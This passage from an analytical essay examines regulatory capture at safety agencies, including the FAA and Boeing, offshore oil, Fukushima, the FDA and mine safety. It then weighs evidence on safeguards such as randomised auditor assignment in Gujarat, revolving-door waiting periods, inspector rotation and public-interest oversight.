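The FAA itself was certifying every new MAX at the time, so delegation of the final certificate did not cause this accident. By the final inspection, the cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts. The failure happened earlier, on the factory floor, where the FAA's audits were numerous but poorly targeted. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted more than 300 in three years, when policy required only 54. Inspectors largely chose what to examine, often based on their own experience, and seldom visited outside the first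 shift on weekdays. When violations recurred at one supplier, the FAA at least three times accepted "institutionalized inertia" as the cause, then approved inspection changes that did not address it.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law made 15 findings and 31 recommendations about Boeing's safety culture, its system for managing safety risks and the FAA's ability to oversee that system. One problem was that Boeing employees thought the new system should run alongside the company's existing safety processes without disturbing them. The auditors found that Boeing was keeping factory violations out of the new system.

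All of this could be explained without capture. An agency that cannot track what it has audited may be lenient because it is disorganised, and the managers who made the 2023 request may have wanted to free their inspectors for other work. But their mistaken belief that quality was improving favoured Boeing, and they held it while their own figures were getting worse. They may have adopted the company's view of itself, though a single episode cannot establish that.

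### The return of authority

After the door-plug failure, the FAA demanded an improvement plan from Boeing within 90 days and limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. It then gradually relaxed its controls. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to use designees for three years from 1 June. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency took turns issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating each week (FAA, 2025).

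On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue these certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) based the decision on eight months of "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It said its inspectors would now spend more time on earlier stages of production. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the production limit had meanwhile risen to 47 a month.

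The alternating weeks were a much better test than anything the FAA had in 2023, because they compared Boeing's designees with government inspectors on similar aircraft over the same months. The agency's reason for the change makes sense after the door-plug failure, which an earlier check might have prevented. But the FAA's announcement contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many aircraft each group inspected, what they found or how large a difference the agency would have accepted.

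Those numbers matter because serious faults are rare. Suppose government inspectors and designees each certified 160 aircraft, about half of what Boeing would build in eight months at 40 a month, and one aircraft in 50 had a serious fault that a good inspector would catch. The government inspectors would find about three. Designees who missed half the serious faults in their aircraft would find one or two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The comparison could show that designees were as good at finding common, minor problems, but it would provide little evidence of how well they found the faults most likely to kill someone.

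Boeing's designees also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, which gave them and their managers a reason to be careful. The pressure to deliver on time may be greater now that no government inspector takes over the following week. When designees last had this job, Boeing could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which could leave them too little time to examine it before delivery. FAA inspectors avoided this by making Boeing book inspections in advance. The agency did not say in July 2026 whether Boeing must also book inspections with its designees.

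## The record of other safety agencies

The evidence of capture at the FAA concerns particular offices and managers. Critics have also alleged capture, often more confidently, at the agencies that regulate offshore oil, nuclear power, medicines and mines. Under Carpenter and Moss's three standards of proof, a claim of capture in each case must define the public interest, show a shift away from it, and show that the industry helped cause that shift.

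### Offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Department of the Interior, regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them.

While the well was still leaking, Time's *The Minerals Management Service* declared that the agency was captured beyond doubt. The manager of its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had explained his inspectors' habit of accepting gifts by saying that they went skeet shooting with oil company staff. In a worse scandal in 2008, the department's inspector general reported on a group that collected royalties in the form of oil and gas. Nine of the 19 accused employees had taken gifts from the industry, and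 two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Carrigan's *Captured by Disaster* (2014) concedes that at first glance the agency was perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history.

The evidence about the MMS's rules matters more than the parties. A presidential commission found that the agency did not require a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a sealed well is leaking. A misreading of that test contributed to the blowout. The agency also had no detailed rules for testing the cement that seals a well. According to the National Academies, both companies and officials misplaced their trust in blowout preventers, the devices meant to close a well in an emergency. Several reports had warned that these devices could fail.

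Industry also acted to keep the rules light. Grossman (2011) quotes the commission's finding that attempts to increase oversight were "regularly and intensely resisted". The history of one rule fits that finding. In the early 1990s the MMS and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, began working on plans under which each operator would identify and manage its own hazards. The agency started to write a rule in 2006 but made the plans compulsory only after the spill.

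Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, places much more weight on elected politicians and the public. Every law on offshore oil and gas that Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 was meant mainly to encourage exploration or collect more revenue. The first waived royalties on many new leases in water more than 200 metres deep, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Between 1982 and 1995, staff of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. They testified at only one such hearing in the next 14 years, and it was mostly about drilling on land.

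Public opinion had moved the same way. In April 1990, Americans who prioritized the environment over economic growth outnumbered those who prioritized growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, those who prioritized growth led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs generally do not cause spills.

Carrigan also doubts the popular theory that collecting royalties corrupted the agency's safety work. The royalty staff worked in Colorado and the safety staff mostly near the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even exchanging production data. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he argued that most of the scandalous behaviour occurred in the royalty unit, which did not inspect rigs. The gifts at Lake Charles are an exception, because inspectors took them.

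His account of public opinion explains the pressure to drill better than it explains the missing safety rules. A voter can want more oil and also want every well tested for leaks, and the pollsters did not ask about leak tests. The industry may also have been partly responsible for Congress's lack of interest. In *Congress Blinded by that Black Gold*, the watchdog group POGO blames the oil companies' hold over the relevant committees, though its claim that the industry "owns" Congress is an unmeasured accusation.

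It is reasonable to say that the public interest requires companies to show they can control a well before they drill in deep water. The agency's rules fell behind that standard as companies moved into deeper water, and the companies resisted attempts to strengthen the rules. This makes corrosive capture plausible. It remains unproved, because Congress, two presidents and much of the public were also pressing for more drilling, and nobody has shown how much stricter the rules would have been without the industry's resistance.

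A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Moss and Carpenter cite this as an example of abolishing a captured regulator and starting again. Carrigan's evidence suggests that the division changed little. The leasing and safety bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and officials identified 49 points where the two depended on each other. The new drilling rules, the safety plans and a larger budget were more substantial reforms.

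### Nuclear power

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The plant lost the electricity it needed for cooling, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made. It described the relationship between the power companies and their regulators as a typical example of regulatory capture, a term few official inquiries have used so directly.

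The commission's best evidence is that the Nuclear Safety Commission, one of two bodies responsible for reactor safety, asked the power companies to write the justification for one of its own decisions. It had told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity, because it was very unlikely. The investigators had to use their legal powers to obtain this evidence after the other body, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, failed to answer several requests.

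A committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers developed the standard method for estimating tsunami heights, and the investigators judged that the power companies had been improperly involved. The safety agency adopted the method without checking it properly. From 2006, the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions.

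One rival explanation is that the safety agency's officials were following government policy, since the agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Successive governments had wanted reactors because Japan has little oil or gas. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges the common view that regulators failed at Fukushima and in the Gulf because they combined such missions. Kurokawa offered a second explanation in his introduction to the English version of the report, where he blamed Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that this excused the people who had made the decisions. His explanation also doesn't account for American regulators, who lack those habits but have deferred to firms in similar ways.

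Government support for nuclear power may well explain why the regulators were receptive, but it did not require them to have the companies write the reasons for exempting themselves from a precaution. If the public interest required each plant to survive a long power failure, the regulators moved policy away from the public interest, and the companies knowingly helped them. The case for corrosive capture is therefore stronger here than in offshore oil. Whether the capture was strong depends on whether the alternative is a new regime or no regulation. Japan evidently believed a new regime would do better, since it replaced the two bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, but that does not mean the public would have been safer with no regulation at all.

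The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was much less independent of the president at the start of 2026 than it had been two years earlier. In February 2025 an executive order required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. Another order in May required the commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June the president dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. These changes bring the regulator closer to a government that wants more reactors, the arrangement that Kurokawa's commission criticised in Japan. Neither these changes nor the links that Gordon and Hafer found earlier between campaign money and nuclear inspections are in themselves evidence of capture by industry.

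### Medicines

Critics accuse the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of two opposite faults. Some say the expensive trials it requires protect large drug companies from small ones. As Carpenter and Moss recount, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that workplace-safety and environmental rules hurt small firms more than large ones, and called this "predation". Thomas later claimed to have found a similar effect for food and drug regulation. Others say the FDA approves drugs too readily because the companies pay for its reviews.

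Carpenter attributes much of the FDA's independence to its reputation for expertise. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. Doctors abroad discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress gave the FDA wider powers in 1962, and doctors and investors came to place great weight on its approval. A drug company that attacks the agency's competence also reduces the value of its existing approvals, and will have to bring its next drug to the same reviewers.

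The public supports strict regulation of medicines too. Carpenter and Moss cite a Harris poll from around 2010 in which 70 per cent of Americans wanted stricter regulation of their safety. An elected politician who tried to weaken the FDA on the industry's behalf would therefore be taking a risk.

Carpenter's 2004 model challenges the claim about large firms. In the model, a neutral regulator approves these firms' drugs sooner because it knows the firms better. For example, officials might want evidence worth 36 months of trial data before approving a drug. A company with ten earlier drugs has already shown them how it runs trials and reports side effects, and they might count that record as 12 months of data. Its new drug would then need 24 months of data, while an equally safe drug from a newcomer would need 36. A researcher would find that the large company waited a year less, even though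 nobody had lobbied and the officials had applied the same standard to both companies.

Even if large drug companies get approvals sooner because they have more experience, this advantage may discourage small firms from entering the market. A better test for capture would compare a large company with a small one that had submitted as many drugs. If the large company still got its approvals sooner, experience could not explain the difference. Moss and Carpenter note that Carpenter and Michael Ting reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with a game-theoretic model, which also applies to licences and permits. Safety agencies that approve reactors or aircraft could therefore produce the same pattern.

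The evidence of pressure from fees and deadlines is more troubling. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency has promised to meet target review times, now usually ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the targets with industry representatives. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three colleagues reported that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market and severe warnings.

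A reviewer can rush to meet a deadline without favouring the company, and patients wanted faster reviews too. In the late 1980s AIDS patients had protested outside the FDA because people were dying while promising drugs awaited approval. The fees also paid for more reviewers. Any assessment of the public interest should count the patients harmed by delay as well as those harmed by unsafe drugs, and on that measure a faster FDA may have done more good than harm.

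Public records show that the industry deliberately took part in setting the targets, so the third standard is easier to meet here than the second. The evidence supports the conclusion that industry influences how quickly the FDA decides, and that deadlines sometimes make its decisions worse. It is not enough to conclude that the companies have captured drug approval as a whole.

### Mines

On 5 April 2010, two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, a blast at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An essay published by Edge traces both disasters to the capture of the agencies that were supposed to prevent them. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, part of the Department of Labor, writes safety rules for mines, inspects them and penalises violations.

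The accusation that the Mine Safety and Health Administration serves the mining industry rests partly on who has led it. President George W. Bush put David Lauriski, a former mining executive, in charge, with deputies who had managed other mining companies. President Trump's first choice, David Zatezalo, had run a coal company with repeated safety violations. BuzzFeed News' *Under Trump, Repeat Mine Safety Violators Have Less To Fear* reports that under Zatezalo the agency undercut a rule that allows severe penalties for mines with a pattern of violations. The agency released one West Virginia company from pattern-of-violations status in a settlement that a member of an independent federal commission called an "illegal act".

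Inspection records placed the Upper Big Branch mine among the worst offenders, but officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration never cited it as one. Investigators led by Davitt McAteer, a former head of the agency, found that the mine's owner had used its political power to challenge federal and state regulators. But the influence of industry appointees cannot easily explain the agency's failure, because Joe Main, who led it when the mine exploded, had spent much of his career as a safety official for the miners' union.

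Inspectors answer to managers, managers to political appointees, and appointees to an elected president. Gordon and Hafer (2013), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, reason that enforcement should therefore change when the people at the top change, or change their minds, even if the coal companies still want the same things. They found that appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond the industry's influence. Regulators also became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters.

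A permanently captured agency would not behave this way, because the companies dislike fines under every president. But the finding does not show whether a president chose a coal executive because coal companies had donated money or because voters wanted lighter regulation.

Responses to disasters also make it harder to judge what the public interest requires. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* compares mines before and after a disaster elsewhere in their state. In the second year afterwards, their accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower and their productivity was 11 per cent lower. At standard values for lives and injuries, the lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety. By that measure, the stricter period served the public interest less well than the one before it. Miners might reasonably reject a measure that weighs their deaths against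 coal output, and some of the change may have come from frightened managers rather than inspectors. Even so, a critic cannot assume that the level of enforcement just after a disaster is the proper standard and that every later decline is capture.

The record therefore suggests that enforcement weakens under some leaders and recovers under others, and that industry is one cause among several. Enforcement can also be weakened from outside the agency. Kelly reports in *Trump's Latest Target* that the current Trump administration has made deep cuts to the separate body that hears legal disputes over mine safety. Fines deter a company less if nobody is available to settle its appeals.

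### Conditions that accompany weak and strong influence

None of these four cases shows that the public would have been better off with no safety regulation. The Japanese regulators come closest to strong capture, if the comparison is with replacing the agency. The cases fit Moss and Carpenter's suspicion that strong capture is rare and weak capture common, though in three of them even weak capture is hard to distinguish from regulators doing what elected politicians wanted.

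| Regulator | Its own expertise | Who besides the industry paid attention | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals Management Service | Behind the industry in deep water | Congress, mainly about revenue and new leases | Corrosive capture plausible but unproved |
| Japan's nuclear regulators | Relied on the power companies for key judgements | A ministry that promoted nuclear power | Corrosive capture well supported |
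| Food and Drug Administration | Strong and widely respected | Doctors, patients, researchers and the press | Pressure through fees and deadlines, but no general capture |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | Experienced inspectors | The miners' union, and the wider public after disasters | Influence varies with political leaders |

Industry had the most influence where the regulator depended on industry's knowledge and few outsiders followed the details. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found a similar pattern when he compared the FDA and two other public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates firearms dealers. He attributed the health agencies' greater independence from industry partly to their own scientific competence. Outside attention also does little for safety unless it focuses on safety. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports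 on how the Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected revenue and only seven on how it managed offshore energy.

These conditions tend to occur together, so four cases cannot show which matters most. An agency with respected experts attracts attention from researchers and journalists, which gives it a reason to keep those experts. A drug can also harm people in every constituency, whereas a mine explosion mostly kills people who work there. The FDA might have powerful supporters even if its scientists were less distinguished.

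### The bias from studying disasters

Three of the four cases are well known because people died or had to leave their homes. Studying only such cases can make capture look more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 safety agencies are captured, and capture doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 4 per cent. Over ten years, about 7 of the captured agencies and 15 of the others would have at least one disaster. Someone who studied only those 22 agencies would find capture in about a third of them, although only a fifth of all agencies are captured.

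The inquiries that follow disasters are a second source of error. Investigators read emails and question inspectors, and they discover friendships and favours that nobody would otherwise have looked for. If they found such ties at all 7 captured agencies and at half of the other 15, about 14 of the 22 would look captured, twice the true number. Gifts and shooting trips at agencies that have had no disaster seldom make the news, so researchers have little to compare the inquiries' findings with.

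A single event can greatly change a safety record, as it did for offshore oil spills. In the ten years before 1975, offshore operations in US waters spilled more than 430,000 barrels, or about 43,000 a year. From 1975 to 2009 they spilled about 121,000, or roughly 3,500 a year. An observer in 2009 could have called this a success for regulation. The Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 raised the average for 1975 to 2010 to about 139,000 barrels a year, more than three times the pre-1975 rate. The rules for deep-water drilling were just as weak in 2009, but the weakness had not shown up in the spill figures.

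Whether a disaster happens also depends on what the firm does. The regulators who failed at Fukushima also oversaw the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre of the earthquake. Onagawa shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build it on higher ground. If TEPCO had done the same at Fukushima, parliament would probably never have investigated the regulators, even though they would have been just as dependent on the power companies.

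Studying only disasters exaggerates how many agencies are captured, though it also misses captured agencies that have avoided disaster by luck. Looking for successes can create the opposite bias. An early table of contents for Carpenter and Moss's book put its case studies, including those on offshore oil and mines, under a heading about misdiagnosed capture and regulatory success. Cases selected to illustrate that theme would make strong capture look rare even if it were not. To estimate fairly how often capture occurs, researchers would have to choose agencies without regard to their accidents or reputations and examine each one equally closely.

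## Which safeguards have been tested

Reformers have proposed remedies for almost every way an industry can influence its regulator, but researchers have tested few of them. A remedy also has to match the problem. Banning officials from taking industry jobs will not help one who sides with an airline because she cannot check its figures, and hiring more engineers will not make an official stricter if she is hoping for a job offer.

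| Source of influence | Proposed remedy | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays its own inspector | Random assignment, pay from a common fund, repeat checks | Randomised experiment |
| Hope of an industry job | Waiting periods | Payroll records |
| Long personal contact | Rotation, mixed inspection teams | Indirect |
| No voice for the public | A formal seat for public-interest groups | Mostly theory |
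| Dependence on industry's knowledge | In-house experts | Comparisons of a few agencies |
| Pressure through politicians | Secure funding, court review | Mostly argument |
| Concealment | Whistleblower protection, independent investigators | Individual cases |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants had been required to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Many of these plants chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and wrote the report.

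Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements. This happened even though audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

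Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes there:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
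3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the researchers also repeated readings at some of those plants, so they could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

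Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit on particles from boiler chimneys, but repeat readings found 59 per cent of plants above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while only 19 per cent of repeat readings fell in that range. If plants had clustered there because industry had obtained a limit they could just meet, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

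Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that did not choose or pay them, so the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was prepared to act on honest reports mainly when they showed extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent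 of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases just above it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. They also warn that the results might weaken if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

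The experiment shows that a conflict of interest can ruin inspections even when the inspectors are qualified and the penalties for lying are severe. It also shows that private inspectors can do much better if someone other than the company they inspect chooses, pays and checks them. Boeing's designees, who made safety findings for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries, had a similar conflict, and evaluators of AI models may have one too if developers pay them.

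The full scheme would be hard to copy in aircraft certification. No test for poor judgements about flight software is as simple as a second pollution reading, which can expose a false figure within two weeks. Engineers may also need years to learn one design, so frequent random assignment would waste their knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must first get to know a client. The FAA could still have its own engineers redo a random sample of designees' findings, and pay designees from a fund that Boeing finances but does not control.

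### Waiting periods before industry jobs

US law does not generally stop officials from joining firms they have regulated. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that the current rules mainly restrict attempts to influence former colleagues. Officials whose basic salary reaches a set threshold count as senior and may not contact their old agency about its business for a year after leaving.

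Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used that pay threshold to identify employees who were considering industry jobs. In federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, they found unusually many employees paid just below it at 35 agencies. About 31 per cent of staff at these agencies were responding to the rule, and they gave up about $11,000 in pay to avoid it. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was exempt until 2013, the clustering appeared only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence that officials think about industry jobs while they are still regulating.

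The restriction itself seems to achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a model to their data and estimated that abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.3 per cent and recruitment by 0.1 per cent. The Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports an estimate that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.14 per cent. Leniency here means a lighter burden on companies, which does not always harm the public.

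The effect is small, probably because a waiting period takes away little of the financial gain from changing jobs. If an official could earn $60,000 a year more at an airline for ten years, a rule that kept her out for one of those years would reduce her gain from $600,000 to $540,000. The federal rule is weaker, because she can take the job immediately as long as she does not contact her old agency. Waiting also reduces the value of her contacts, as the Cato Institute notes, but it reduces the value of her technical skill much less.

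The salary threshold discourages some of the ablest staff from taking senior posts, an effect that the recruitment figures do not measure. Employees who stayed just below the threshold had earned more promotions and larger bonuses than their colleagues, but they accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. A longer ban would give them more reason to stay below the threshold.

Other evidence on these restrictions is mixed. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, earlier studies found that the restrictions had little effect on state utility commissioners and legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, in a sample of people with jobs at large US companies, just over a third of the former officials had started within two years of leaving government. A two-year ban would have delayed only that third. O'Donnell and Vannutelli (2025) found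 that revolving-door laws reduced the number of new candidates for state legislatures, especially highly educated ones. Such laws could also deter engineers from joining an agency that needs them, though inspectors may respond differently from politicians.

The case for longer bans is even weaker for safety agencies. The earlier version of the payroll study found no significant clustering at the Departments of Transportation and Labor, which include the FAA and the mine safety agency. Perhaps officials there are less interested in industry jobs, or too few earn enough for the rule to matter.

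### Rotation and mixed teams

An agency can rotate inspectors between firms before friendships or favours develop. Gujarat similarly limited auditors to three years at a plant, but this did not prevent widespread false reporting. Auditors who had to leave one plant needed another to hire them, so they still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

Rotation should work better for government inspectors, whom firms do not choose, but it can destroy useful cooperation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite explain this with John Scholz's example of a company that emits sulphur. Each cell in the table below gives the pollution removed in a year and the cost to the company.

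| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes 25 more tons by insisting on every rule, whatever the other does. But if both act this way, they remove 25 fewer tons, at a cost $1 million higher, than if both had cooperated.

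Repeated contact can solve the problem, because each side can punish the other at the next visit. Let T be a player's payoff from exploiting a cooperative opponent, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when neither does, and S the payoff from being exploited. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next encounter, which falls if another encounter is less likely. If each player copies the other's last move, cooperation can last only if

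δ > (T − R) ÷ (T − P) and δ > (T − R) ÷ (R − S).

Both fractions equal one half for the agency (25 ÷ 50) and for the company (1 ÷ 2), so cooperation requires δ to be above one half. Cooperation would break down if the agency moved inspectors so often that a manager had less than an even chance of dealing with the same one again. The agency could avoid this if each new inspector read the file and treated the company according to its record.

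Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture and corruption. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, agencies were less inclined to prosecute when the same inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies. This could reflect productive cooperation or capture, and the study could not establish which.

A possible compromise was to rotate only the principal inspectors. By the FAA's estimates, this would have cost less than a tenth as much as rotating all inspectors, and the trouble at Southwest centred on a principal inspector. The agency would still have lost some of those inspectors' knowledge of each airline.

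A mixed inspection team pairs an inspector who knows the firm with one from another office or profession, so the agency keeps the first inspector's knowledge. If each had a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a violation as a favour, and they decided independently, both would overlook it 4 per cent of the time. But their decisions might not be independent. At Southwest, a supervisor overruled inspectors who wanted to investigate, and could have overruled a second inspector who reported to him too. The nearest thing to a test of mixed teams is the repeat readings in Gujarat, which staff from separate institutions carried out.

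### A seat for public-interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite would keep inspectors in place and have public-interest groups watch them. In *Tripartism* (1991), they proposed giving these groups a formal role in enforcement, with the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved.

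Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive the report. If the inspector let a dangerous machine keep running, the representative could take the case to court. By the early 1990s most Australian states had adopted similar reforms. The group that monitors the regulator may also have a private stake in the rules. For example, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car-rental companies could defend rules on the quality of new cars.

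A firm could try to capture the group as well as the agency. Suppose lenient treatment is worth $10 million to a firm, and winning over each body costs $3 million. Capturing the agency alone is profitable. If three groups also have the right to sue, the firm must win over four bodies for $12 million, which is more than lenient treatment is worth. But the simplest version of the proposal gives the seat to a single group, so the firm can capture both bodies for $6 million and still gain $4 million.

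Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to stop group leaders from selling out. They argue that members could replace a leader who did, that rival groups could bid for the seat, and that nobody would try to bribe a campaigner like Ralph Nader. This works only if members can find out what their leader agreed to. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that the proposal does not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. For example, a group might come to depend on a firm's data just as the agency does.

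A group could also be too hostile to the firm, because a public fight may attract more members than a sensible agreement. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to become more cooperative once they have real power, but they describe their case as "purely theoretical".

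Experience offers modest support for consumer representation as a safeguard. According to Moss and Carpenter, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found that such programmes work better if the representatives share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy. Representatives therefore need more than a legal right to attend. Ayres and Braithwaite also propose that the state fund weaker groups to hire technical consultants, because without this help the groups could hardly keep up with an industry that files thousands of pages.

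### Several agencies or better experts

Laffont and Martimort favour dividing oversight between agencies, while McCarty's work suggests that division could backfire. Whether division helps depends on why a regulator is lenient. Suppose a manufacturer wants to hide a weak aircraft part. If either the test results or the maintenance records would reveal the danger on their own, and each goes to a different agency, the manufacturer must persuade both agencies to keep quiet. But if an engineer can recognise the danger only by comparing the two, dividing them may mean that nobody notices it.

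Japan had two bodies responsible for reactor safety before the Fukushima accident, and both deferred to the power companies. Dividing oversight between agencies can also be expensive. The Gupta Governance Institute mentions research in which companies overseen by several agencies had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Dividing an agency therefore makes sense only if the main danger is secret favours and each part would have enough experts to understand what it finds.

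In-house expertise directly addresses an agency's lack of knowledge. The main evidence for it is that agencies with strong scientists, such as the Food and Drug Administration, are more independent, but these agencies also get more public attention, which may also explain their independence. Moss and Carpenter report two other suggestions from Kwak. An agency could have panels of outside academics review its data, and it could have "devil's advocates" on its staff argue against the prevailing view.

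An agency also has to keep the experts it trains. If engineers can earn more only by becoming managers or leaving for industry, those who stay in technical work will often be the least experienced. A separate career path would let engineers reach senior pay as specialists, but the payroll study suggests that a job restriction starting at a certain salary would make those senior posts less attractive.

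### Budgets, courts and the White House

Secure funding would stop legislators from punishing an agency by cutting its budget. Congress could set a fee in law that firms must pay whether or not they like the agency's decisions. But drug companies gained a say in the Food and Drug Administration's deadlines through the regular renewal of its fees. In Gujarat, auditors were paid from a central fund, so no plant could withhold pay from a strict auditor.

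Financial independence does not protect officials from every kind of influence. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that employees clustered below the salary threshold mainly at agencies with more autonomy, which were freer to charge companies fees, manage their own staff and issue rules without White House review. Those agencies also imposed 51 per cent fewer paperwork rules. The comparison does not prove that autonomy caused the leniency, because the agencies differed in other ways, including how much the industries they oversaw paid.

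Courts can strike down a captured decision if the agency cannot support it with evidence. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of her work, the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill values court review because weak parties can use it too and because lifetime tenure makes federal judges harder to influence. But judges act only after a decision, and only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. Courts are therefore more useful against a bad rule than against a skipped inspection, which outsiders may never hear about.

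The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews major rules. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that this office is difficult to capture because it deals with every industry. They want it to review agencies' failures to act as well as their proposed rules. This would matter for corrosive capture, which often takes the form of a rule that an agency never writes. They also want agencies to review old rules regularly, so that a firm would have to defend a favourable rule more than once. However, the office serves the president, so it may add to the pressure on an agency if the president wants lenient regulation.

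### Whistleblowers and accident investigators

Inspectors and designees knew about dangers at Southwest and Boeing before the public did. Whistleblower protections make it safer for them to speak, but a legal right to complain may not be enough. The FAA took Bobby Boutris off oversight of Southwest for five months after an anonymous complaint, and he and Douglas Peters got results only after going outside the agency. Employees need a reporting channel that is outside the control of the managers they are accusing.

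A reward can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Tripartism* reports a surge of suits, mostly against defence contractors, after Congress strengthened the law in the 1980s. The surge shows that people responded to the incentive, but not that contractors became more honest.

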